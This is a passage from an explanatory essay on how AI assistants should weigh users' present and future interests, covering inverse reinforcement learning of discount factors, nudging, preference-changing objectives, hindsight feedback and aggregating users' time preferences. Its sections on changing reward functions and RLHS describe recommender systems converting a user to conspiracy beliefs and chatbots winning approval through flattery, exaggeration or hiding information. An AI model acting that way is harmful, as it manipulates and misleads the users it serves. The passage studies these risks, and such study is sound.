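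Suppose an assistant advises both people using a discount factor of 0.95. It should recommend the programme to the first person, for whom it is worth 4.45, and advise the second against it, because it is worth −0.8 to her. But the assistant cannot tell from their behaviour which of the two it is advising.

The second person's rewards are the first person's plus 9 now and minus 15 next year. These changes cancel only at a discount factor of 0.6, because 0.6 × 15 = 9. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it is the only ambiguity that remains in the rewards once the discount factor and the workings of the environment are known, and no amount of data removes it.

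Skalse and Abate extended this result to people who discount hyperbolically or in any other non-exponential way. For both naïve and sophisticated people, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a form of potential shaping adapted to their discount function. In nearly every environment, each reward function therefore has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the person's second weight divided by their first. For someone with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, that factor is 0.5, but the same problem still arises in some environments because the later weights differ from exponential ones, starting with the third, which would be 1/4.

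A user with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.57, whereas the long-run criterion would give it 0.95. An economist can't work out what is best for her without her present bias from her behaviour, even with a perfect record of it.

Most of the proofs' assumptions favour the algorithm, which has unlimited data and knows the discount function, the noise level and the environment. The main restriction is that every sequence of choices must end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights can otherwise add up to infinity. However, the theorem proves only that a misleading reward function exists, and that function may be absurd. Most people find exercise tiring and good health pleasant, and an assistant that assumes this rules out the second person in the example.

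Economists make such assumptions formally. Rawat and Rust explain that economists can often identify the rewards by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. They describe a 2026 study of serialised stories that sets the reward of giving up on the series to zero and uses that to work out how much people value the next episode. They also warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". A model that assumes the wrong reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when their situation changes. This matters for assistants because they change people's situations by giving them new options.

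### When the assumed discount rate is wrong

In practice, an algorithm won't know the discount function exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for all the standard behavioural models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a learned reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. At that distance, the two functions have little in common. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports the same sensitivity to small errors in the observed behaviour.

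In an extreme version of the health programme, a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. If the programme gave someone 944 units of pleasure now and 989 units of misery next year, it would be worth about +4 to her at a discount factor of 0.95 and about −5 at 0.96. Physiotherapy doesn't affect anyone that strongly, and an algorithm that limits rewards to a plausible size would exclude this case. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that small errors usually do harm. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which the error in the learned rewards shrank as the behavioural model became more accurate.

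*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how often the problem arises. The researchers learned discount factors and rewards together from the behaviour of simulated people who want the same things but look different distances ahead. With three such people in each of three small test environments, only the true discount factors could explain everybody's behaviour. With two people in the simplest environment, every combination of discount factors they tried fitted the behaviour perfectly with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks.

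Even with three people, one of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms ranked them correctly by patience but misestimated how patient each person was. The approach also requires people to share a reward function. Yao and colleagues mention doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds, and those doctors plausibly have the same aim. Alice and another user may differ both in how much they value health and in how patient they are, so a system that pooled their data could mistake one difference for the other.

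### A system that changes the user's discounting

An assistant may not need an accurate picture of how someone discounts the future to influence what they do. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who discount hyperbolically and are trying to reach a goal, such as doing their daily physiotherapy, while a distraction like television is closer at hand. At each step, an AI system can leave the person alone or make her temporarily more patient, for instance by reminding her that physiotherapy will get her back to a favourite sport. The system scores +1 if she reaches the goal, −1 if she ends up at the distraction and −0.1 for every nudge.

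The system was given each person's discount rate but had to learn from experience how her actions changed her situation. Over 5,000 trials in random environments, systems that wrongly modelled people as exponential discounters did better than a system that modelled them as hyperbolic. For a person with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt), Moore and colleagues recommend a fixed exponential factor of 1/(1 + k). The two curves give the same weight one step ahead, and the exponential one falls faster after that.

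The exponential model therefore underestimates people's patience and nudges them more readily. Suppose k is 1, television is available now and worth 0.3, and the goal is two steps further away and worth 1. The person values the goal at 1/3 and would choose it without a nudge. The exponential model values it at 0.5² = 0.25, predicts that she will watch television and nudges her unnecessarily. The hyperbolic model estimated people's valuations more accurately, but it more often failed to nudge someone who needed it. When it was given the true rules of the environment instead of having to learn them, it matched the best possible policy.

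Part of the difference may come from the systems' assumptions about nudges rather than from discounting. The systems with fixed exponential factors assumed that a nudge makes people perfectly patient, whereas the hyperbolic system used the nudge's true effect, which is usually smaller. Overestimating the effect of nudges also leads a system to use more of them.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to real users. The environments had at most 20 states, and the system was given k instead of having to learn it. Moore and colleagues suggest estimating k with a questionnaire about money, but choices about money are a poor guide to patience. Their simulated people also never reverse their preferences, although such reversals are the main reason to use a hyperbolic model. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a planner with non-exponential weights needs a policy that changes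 over time to handle these reversals. When Moore and colleagues had a system learn the exponential factor from behaviour, it did worse at first than a system using the fixed factor, though the gap narrowed for distant goals. They suggest starting from the fixed factor and updating it as data comes in, which seems sensible for an assistant with a new user.

The scoring rule deserves as much attention as the discount function. It treats the goal as better than the distraction however the person weighs them, and the study counts a missed nudge as worse than a needless one. The system uses her time weights to predict what she will do, then tries to change them. It doesn't use them to decide what is good for her. That is defensible if she installed a physiotherapy app because she wanted to do her physiotherapy, but a general assistant hasn't been given a goal like this to pursue.

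If an assistant did use her weights to decide what is good for her, its reasoning would be circular. Once it had made her more patient, she would approve of the nudge under her new weights, much as Bob approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. Nudges would also make her choices poor evidence of her usual weights. If a reminder raises her discount factor from 0.6 to 0.9 for an afternoon, a system that learns from that afternoon will overestimate her usual patience and plan accordingly. It should at least record which choices followed a nudge and leave them out of its estimate.

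### From describing a user to acting for her

A good estimate of Alice's time weights helps an assistant predict her choices, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should choose for her. Even if the assistant knew her β and δ for certain, a defender of present requests, an economist who uses the long-run criterion and a neutralist could accept those values and still disagree about which of the two should count.

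Acting on a prediction is easier to justify when Alice still makes the decision. An assistant that expects her to cancel Thursday's physiotherapy can ask on Monday whether she wants a slot that she can't cancel. An assistant is much harder to defend if it uses a discount rate learned from her behaviour to decide how much of her salary to move into her pension, and does so without telling her. She never stated that rate and might reject it if she saw it. The rate may not reflect her patience either, because someone who is short of cash this month turns down the same investments as someone who doesn't care about next year.

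Asking Alice directly would fill some of these gaps. Benthall and Shekman list adequate requests for user input among the duties the law might one day place on AI assistants. Alice can say whether she enjoyed the exercise class, which gives the algorithm the known reward it needs. She can say whether the Friday burger is a treat or a lapse, and whether she skipped a session because she was tired or because she couldn't afford it. The assistant can also ask her about choices she hasn't faced yet, such as whether she would put in effort next year for a benefit the year after, to find out whether she is present-biased or just doesn't value the benefit much.

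A user's answers are also imperfect evidence. Stated discount rates vary with the size of the sum, as Thaler found, and asking about next year elicits the planner's perspective, whose authority is disputed. But the assistant can check answers and behaviour against each other. If Alice says she cares as much about her back at seventy as she does about her back today, but cancels physiotherapy every week, the assistant can show her the cancellations and ask whether to go by her answer or her behaviour.

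## Judging by what the user endorses afterwards

Alice's answer to that question may depend on when the assistant asks it and what it has told her beforehand. Some researchers therefore doubt that the assistant should decide by giving weights to different times. Those weights determine how much next year counts, but not which standards to judge it by if Alice will want different things by then, partly because of her assistant. Alternatives include judging a course of action by whether the person endorses it afterwards, or judging the assistant by whether it followed the norms of its role.

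### Reward functions that change

In standard reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every step, but Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At each step, the person is in a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they would rate the system's actions, including their values, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

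Any of these reward functions can score any step. Alice's fast food gets one score under her reward function tonight, another under the one she had when she asked for help with her diet, and another under the one she will have in ten years. Unless one plan scores best under all of them, the designer has to decide which reward function counts at which step.

Bob rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 as a sceptic and at +100 as a believer. He rates being shown nothing at +10 as a sceptic and at −100 as a believer. Exposure makes him a believer, and a step without it turns him back into a sceptic.

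A real-time objective scores each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Over three steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system converts him. An initial objective scores every step by the reward function he starts with, so exposure scores −100 each time and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and convert him again if he drifts away. Regular retraining may not help, because a believer will ask for more exposure.

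A final objective scores the whole course of events by the reward function Bob has at the end. It comes closest to judging by later endorsement, but does badly here. Even with one step to plan, exposing Bob earns +100, because he is a believer by the time he judges. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this objective. It rewards a chatbot for whatever wins the reader over by the end of the answer, including flattery and hiding information.

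A myopic objective counts only the next step, as Bob would rate it now. It leaves a sceptic alone and keeps feeding a believer.

In another case, from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10. Under the initial objective, which scores everything by his original preferences, the assistant turns him into a poet and keeps him at it indefinitely. So this objective doesn't stop a system from changing a person's preferences, and may even require it to change them. Under the final objective, the best plan is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then have him stop, so that he recovers his old ambition in time to approve of the poems.

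The table lists all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and what the AI system should do under each if Bob starts as a sceptic and Derek starts as an ambitious non-poet.

| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His reward function at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | His reward function at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
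| Initial | His reward function at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The reward functions he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | His current reward function, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
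| Privileged | One reward function that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under their own proposal, ParetoUD, a plan qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under each of the person's possible reward functions. From the qualifying plans, the system picks one for which no other plan scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

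A person's possible selves rarely all agree, and when they don't, the best choice under ParetoUD may be to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

They also argue that no cleverer formula is likely to solve this. Suppose an AI trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's ratings are exactly the same, so a formula that uses only these numbers can't protect Bob from being converted without also leaving Diana on the couch. Most people would want to treat the two cases differently, but their reasons have to come from outside the model.

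The real-time objective can even go against a preference that never changes. Suppose a woman rates being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference puts her in a cheerful state, in which she would rate being left alone at 25 and interference at 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while interfering twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system interferes because she rates both options higher when she is cheerful.

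### Why more weight on the future is not automatically safer

The length of the optimization horizon affects whether influencing someone is worthwhile. A system that looks two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, because that earns 20 and converting him earns 0. With a horizon of three or more steps, it converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for the real-time objective in a simple setting, where the person can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward the system can earn after the change is higher than the best it can earn without the change, then every optimal plan with a long enough horizon changes the person, because the reward lost in changing them is limited while the gain repeats at every later step.

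A longer horizon also lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps, such as building an addictive habit. But a short horizon can hide the harm influence does, as with clickbait, which is partly why YouTube's developers explored longer ones.

The effect of a longer horizon can reverse more than once. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives the higher total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who extended the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and extending it from 10 to 16 would remove that incentive.

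The same difficulty arises with discount factors. If the real-time objective runs forever with a discount factor of δ, converting Bob pays when

−100 + 100δ/(1 − δ) > 10/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is above 0.55. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the same system can show clickbait, which gains 4 points of engagement now and loses 5 at the next step. Clickbait pays when 4 is greater than 5δ, or when δ is below 0.8. No discount factor avoids both problems. Below 0.55 the system shows clickbait, above 0.8 it converts Bob, and in between it does both.

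So designers who want to protect users by giving the future more weight need to check whose preferences determine the later scores. The incentive to convert Bob exists because he scores the later steps as a believer. If he scored every step as a sceptic, a higher δ would make exposure look even worse. Similarly, giving more weight to Alice's satisfaction in ten years, rather than to her blood pressure, rewards her assistant for persuading her not to worry about her health.

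A short horizon is also hard to guarantee. A recommender that picks one video at a time, to maximise how long it expects the user to keep watching in that session, can converge on the behaviour of a system that plans for the whole session, even though it never plans a sequence itself. Carroll and colleagues show that this happens if its developers repeatedly retrain its predictions on the results of its own recommendations and the predictions are accurate enough.

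### Feedback after the consequences

A person may also change her verdict because she learns how things went, even though she still wants the same things. Later endorsement is most useful in these cases, and an experiment supports using it.

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge an answer before anything has come of it. Their ratings therefore rest on a forecast of how useful the answer will be, and the chatbot can make that forecast too rosy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collect the feedback after the consequences instead. Real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them. In their main test, a shopping chatbot learns as follows:

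1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, including whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares the service with that of another shop, and the chatbot learns from the comparison.

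The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained small open models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and scored the outcome for each simulated customer. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with lower scores for overpaying. When one Llama 2 model learned from immediate feedback, customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their outcomes averaged −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41, but outcomes averaged +0.18.

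They then had 200 people shop with a Llama 3 model, half with a version trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
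|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to whether advice helped. But the study took about five minutes, the researchers assigned the requirements, and the hindsight was one fact about a product. The method also treats the user's preferences as fixed, so it corrects mistaken forecasts but doesn't resolve cases where Alice later wants something different without having learned anything new.

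Hindsight also can't correct errors the user never discovers. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement, and would have no reason to complain without learning about the cheaper one.

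The method still depends on time weights, because somebody has to decide how far ahead the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility with a discount factor, δ. In their analysis, if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the later ones can still shift a comparison by up to δᴺ⁺¹/(1 − δ) times the range of possible scores per step. After 100 steps, that is about 0.1 times the range if δ is 0.95, but about 36 times if δ is 0.99. The simulation therefore has to run further for a more patient user, whose δ is higher. An hour of consequences might be enough to judge a restaurant recommendation, but Alice would need much longer to judge a year of takeaways.

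### Reflective endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply the idea of later endorsement to people whose preferences change. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The system should estimate the person's well-being over the whole interaction and try to improve it, but only within certain limits.

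One of these limits is reflective endorsement. At the end of the period, the person looks back with the preferences she has by then. Her dissatisfaction is high if she thinks some readily available change to what happened would have been better. A policy is acceptable only if this dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance. Changes that were not readily available don't count. Alice may wish she had never had back pain, but she can hold her assistant responsible only for what it could have done differently.

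Another limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict that may build up between layers, such as between Alice's craving for a burger and her view of herself as someone who looks after her health. The formula adds up this conflict over time and allows for a discount factor, so a designer still has to decide how much later conflict counts.

Reflective endorsement resembles the final objective but is safer in one respect: it sets a limit, so a system gains nothing from further approval once it has met the tolerance, whereas under the final objective it keeps gaining by making the person's verdict more favourable. Kanwal and Tran also reject ParetoUD as too cautious. Doing nothing always passes its test, so they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that designers should govern it instead of trying to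 eliminate it. Their framework is a sketch without experiments, and it doesn't specify how strict the tolerance should be.

### Endorsement that the assistant produced

The main objection is that an assistant can itself cause the user's endorsement. Once Bob is a believer, he looks back on his conversion without regret, so converting him satisfies the limit on dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also call for bounds on manipulation, and only those bounds could rule out Bob's conversion. They would need a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on whether the person approves afterwards.

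People's later endorsement can mislead even when nobody has manipulated them. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Taylor would probably be glad later to have become either a cook or a teacher, so the assistant can't use that later endorsement to decide which career to encourage.

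One reply is to require the user's approval beforehand as well. As Carroll and colleagues recount the debate, the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test, and proposed that people should have to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects Bob because he would refuse while he is still a sceptic.

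The before-and-after test may still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, even though she doesn't want a nudge while she is tired. Pettigrew is asking for an overall judgement, in which people give some weight to their values at other times, so a tired Diana might hate being nudged and still agree that the trainer should do it. This seems the best of the replies, because it distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's without requiring the designer to decide who deserves protection. It still involves weighting, but Diana herself decides how much her energised self counts.

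Another reply is to judge by the preferences people would have had without the system, as the natural shifts objective does. That also protects Bob, but it rules out some of the benefits of an assistant. Someone may use a therapy chatbot because she doesn't want to become the person she would be without it. And after Alice has talked to her assistant every day for five years, nobody can say what she would want today if it had never existed.

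Some philosophers and AI researchers appeal to an idealised judge, such as the person Alice would be if she knew more and thought faster. An assistant can't consult that version of Alice, so in practice it would act on its designer's guess about what she would say. The same problem arises when an assistant acts as a trustee, because its estimate of what is good for a person may reflect the model's own opinions.

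### Choosing when to ask

Even when the assistant hasn't influenced the user's verdict, somebody has to choose when to evaluate the plan. The woman who joined a gym would reject the plan when she has to exercise and approve of it one period later, when she enjoys the results. Judging the plan only by her later verdict gives that verdict a weight of 1 and the earlier one a weight of 0. An assistant could average her verdicts at several times, but it would need weights, like Pettigrew's weights for different selves. It could also require her approval at every moment, but O'Donoghue and Rabin rejected a similar test because it often fails to rank two courses of action.

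So an assistant that judges by endorsement has to weigh a user's earlier and later verdicts instead of present and future benefits. Endorsement can still help if the assistant considers why a verdict changed. If Alice turns against a diet plan because her blood tests came back worse, her later verdict is better informed and should usually prevail. But if she turns against it because she is hungry, her later verdict is no better informed than her earlier one. An assistant could ask for her view before it acts, soon afterwards, and again when the main consequences are known. If her view changes, it could ask why.

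### The norms of the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than be judged by the user's verdict. We could then judge an assistant as we judge a doctor or a teacher, without waiting to see whether the patient or pupil approves. A teacher who flatters a pupil into liking a bad essay has done the job badly, even if the pupil remains grateful.

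Role norms can supply the information missing from Bob's and Diana's numbers. Urging tired people to exercise is part of the job of a personal trainer like Diana's, but turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of the job of recommending things to read. An assistant that followed such norms also couldn't excuse misleading Alice on the grounds that she was happy with the result. When she ordered the fast food, it would probably remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she wanted to cancel it, then accept her answer if she had set no terms for cancelling.

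This is more practical than trying to predict her verdict in ten years, but each role has its own norms for how much the future counts. A waiter brings whatever the customer orders without considering her health next year, while a dietitian gives it a great deal of weight. People have had generations to work out those norms. A general-purpose assistant may take Alice's dinner order and manage her diet in the same conversation, and its role is too new to have settled norms for when the two conflict. Whoever writes them will have to decide how much weight the assistant should give Alice's future health when she has asked only to order dinner.

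## Can one fixed discount rate serve users who differ?

If a developer fixed a single discount rate for every role and every user, it would fit badly because users differ in patience. Large surveys show these differences, and most of the variation is between people in the same country. A single rate would, however, be easy to state, and an assistant that applied it exponentially would never reverse its own plans.

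### How much patience varies

In 2012, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. They asked each person five such questions, adjusting the later sum after each answer to find the amount at which the person would switch. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) combined the answers with people's ratings of their own willingness to wait. The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, but differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in individual patience.

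Tailoring the rate to each country would therefore achieve little. If an assistant assumed each user had their country's average patience instead of the world's, its typical error would shrink by only about 7%, because 86.5% of the variance in patience is within countries and the square root of 0.865 is 0.93. Some of that variance must be noise from a short questionnaire, so the true benefit is probably a bit larger.

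*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin et al., 2022) found much the same among 13,629 people in 61 countries. American participants chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The study then raised the delayed amount to $600 and $750 for those who chose the $500, and lowered it to $510 and $505 for those who chose to wait. Someone who will wait a year for an extra $5 has a yearly discount factor for money of at least 0.99, and someone who turns down $750 in a year has a factor below 0.67. Differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variance in people's overall scores.

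Warner and Pleeter estimated an even wider range of individual discount rates, from 0 to 70% a year, as cited in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005). At 70%, a benefit five years away keeps about 7% of its weight.

Many people don't even have a single discount rate for money. About 40% of Ruggeri and colleagues' participants discounted gains more steeply than payments. Such a person might prefer receiving $500 now to receiving $550 in a year, but also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. The first choice implies a yearly discount factor below 0.91, and the second implies one above it. The choices in both surveys were all about money. Falk and colleagues also asked a more general question about willingness to wait, but it didn't distinguish between kinds of benefit, so neither survey shows how the same people weigh future back pain or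 time with their children.

The choice of method matters too. Falk and colleagues compared their national averages with a question from another global survey, on whether children should learn thrift, and found almost no correlation (0.09). The correlation with a broader measure of long-term orientation was stronger (0.44). *Universal time preference* combines many studies into an index of national patience, whose correlations with other measures range in strength from 0.34 to 0.90. The surveys agree reasonably well on which countries are patient, but that agreement doesn't come close to establishing that a particular user's discount factor is 0.93.

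### Poverty, risk and taste

Some of this variation reflects people's circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted more steeply in more unequal countries, and discounted gains much more steeply under hyperinflation, when money may be nearly worthless in a year. People with more financial assets were generally more willing to wait, except for the very richest. But earning more or less than the local median made no detectable difference to how steeply a person discounted.

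Some evidence also counts against poverty as the explanation. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* reports a survey of students in 45 countries. Their discounting had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates, and seemed to follow cultural attitudes to time. But the participants outside the West were studying economics or business, so the sample probably misses the people whose choices are most affected by a lack of money.

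Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that borrowing limits, like interest rates, affect answers about delayed payments. Falk and colleagues told respondents to assume that prices would not rise, which removes the effect of inflation but not of financial pressures such as overdue rent. Neither global survey can separate people's preferences from their circumstances, because each questioned people only once. Asking the same people again after their finances improve would help.

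The case against a fixed rate is stronger if people differ in their tastes and not only in their circumstances. If only their circumstances differed, a developer could use the same time weights for everyone and let the assistant estimate each user's risks and needs separately, but this wouldn't work for differences in taste.

### What a misfit costs

Suppose an assistant can obtain a benefit of 50 for a user now or a benefit of 100 in five years. If the user's yearly discount factor is 0.95, the later benefit is worth 100 × 0.95⁵, or about 77, to her now, so she would wait. If the designer fixed the factor at 0.80, the assistant would value the later benefit at about 33 and take the 50, leaving her about 27 worse off by her own discount factor.

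The opposite misfit is costly too. A user whose factor is 0.80 would take the 50, but an assistant set to 0.95 would make him wait for something worth only 33 to him. (A neutralist would deny that waiting harmed him, since he ends up with twice the benefit.)

An error in the rate doesn't always change the choice. In this example, any factor above about 0.87 favours waiting, so a designer who chose 0.90 would still serve the first user well. But errors compound with delay. A factor of 0.95 gives a benefit about 1.2 times as much weight as a factor of 0.80 at one year, 2.4 times as much at five years, and about 170 times as much at thirty years. A crude rate may be good enough for planning next month's meals, but it could lead to serious mistakes in planning a pension.

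### Why averaging does not help

The obvious compromise is to use the average user's rate. For example, Iris and Leo share a house and an assistant that manages its upkeep. Iris has a yearly discount factor of 0.99, and Leo's is 0.90. Every improvement benefits both equally, and the assistant gives their views equal weight.

| Years from now | Iris's weight | Leo's weight | Average weight | Weight at a fixed 0.945 | Average's implied factor for the next year |
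|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 0.568 | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.122 | 0.470 | 0.323 | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 0.059 | 0.989 |

The average weight falls by 5.5% a year at first, but by only about 1% a year after fifty years, because by then Leo's weight has almost vanished and nearly all that remains is Iris's. No single discount rate reproduces the average column, since its rate of decline changes over time.

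This makes the household change its plans. Suppose the assistant can schedule an improvement worth 100 in year ten or one worth 105 in year eleven. Today, the earlier one is worth 62.7 and the later one 63.5, so the assistant plans to wait. When year ten arrives, the earlier improvement is worth 100 and the later one 105 × 0.945, or about 99, so the assistant no longer waits. Iris would have waited on both dates and Leo on neither, so the reversal comes entirely from averaging the two.

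An assistant that used a fixed discount factor of 0.945 would avoid the reversal, but it could reject plans that both Iris and Leo want. For example, a renovation loan might bring 36 units of extra benefit now, cost 125 in ten years and bring another 100 in twenty. The plan gains 4.7 units by Iris's weights, because the benefit in year twenty still matters to her, and 4.6 by Leo's, because he cares mostly about the benefit now. It loses 2.7 at a factor of 0.945, so the assistant would reject it.

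Jackson and Yariv prove that any group whose members discount differently faces this dilemma. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

1. Each member discounts exponentially, and all members evaluate the same stream of outcomes.
2. If every member prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two plans doesn't change when both start later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the plans are identical.
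4. The group's ranking comes from a smooth utility function over plans that cover more than two periods.

The group's discount factor must then equal that of one of its members. If members who share a factor also agree on everything else, that member is a dictator whose preferences decide every choice. For Iris and Leo, the only fixed factors allowed are 0.99 and 0.90. This result requires more than two periods, because a group that only had to weigh today against tomorrow could safely use the average factor.

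If members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging their weights produces exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. A researcher who fitted one curve to the pooled data could find a present bias that no individual member has. A developer who built that curve into each person's assistant would give every user an inconsistency that came from the pooling.

Gollier and Zeckhauser reach a related result for people who divide a common income instead of sharing every outcome. In an efficient division, impatient members consume more early and patient members more later. The group's discount rate is a weighted mean of its members' rates. A member's weight depends on how well they tolerate fluctuations in consumption, which usually rises with how much they consume. The patient members therefore gain influence over time, and the group's rate falls. The rate could stay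 constant if tolerance didn't depend on consumption, but economists generally consider that assumption unrealistic. The model also assumes that everybody can commit to the plan at the start.

### Voting and shifting weights

Choosing the median user's rate doesn't work either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. With convenient numbers, the plans bring these benefits in three periods:

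| Plan | Benefits | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers B to A, another majority prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers A to C. The median voter's favourite is A, which would lose to B in a vote.

Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory participants to choose plans on behalf of other people. They used a different colour of token for each of three periods, and set each recipient's discount factor by varying what each colour was worth to that recipient. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition.

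Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, dispute that definition. Participants made one-off choices and never revisited a plan already under way, so nobody observed them abandoning one. The experiment tested stationarity, the condition that delaying two options equally never changes their order when both are judged from a single date. Stationarity guarantees time consistency only if the group also ranks the future by the same rule at every date, which Millner and Heal call time invariance.

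A group that gives up time invariance can be consistent without a dictator if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Iris and Leo start at 50% each. After ten years, Iris has 72% of the weight and Leo 28%, so the assistant still values the later improvement at about 101 and waits as planned. The household never reverses a plan, but after fifty years Iris has over 99% of the weight and Leo has almost no say over a house he still lives in.

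Other economists relax the unanimity condition instead. According to *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024), Feng and Ke found a modified version compatible with exponential discounting by individuals. Each approach gives up an assumption that seemed harmless.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

The same conflict can arise between two aims of one person. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes somebody who can either work or play each day. A day of play brings 0.5 units of reward, with a discount factor of 0.5, because future play hardly matters to her now. A day of work brings 0.3 units, with a factor of 0.9. She adds the two together:

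| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

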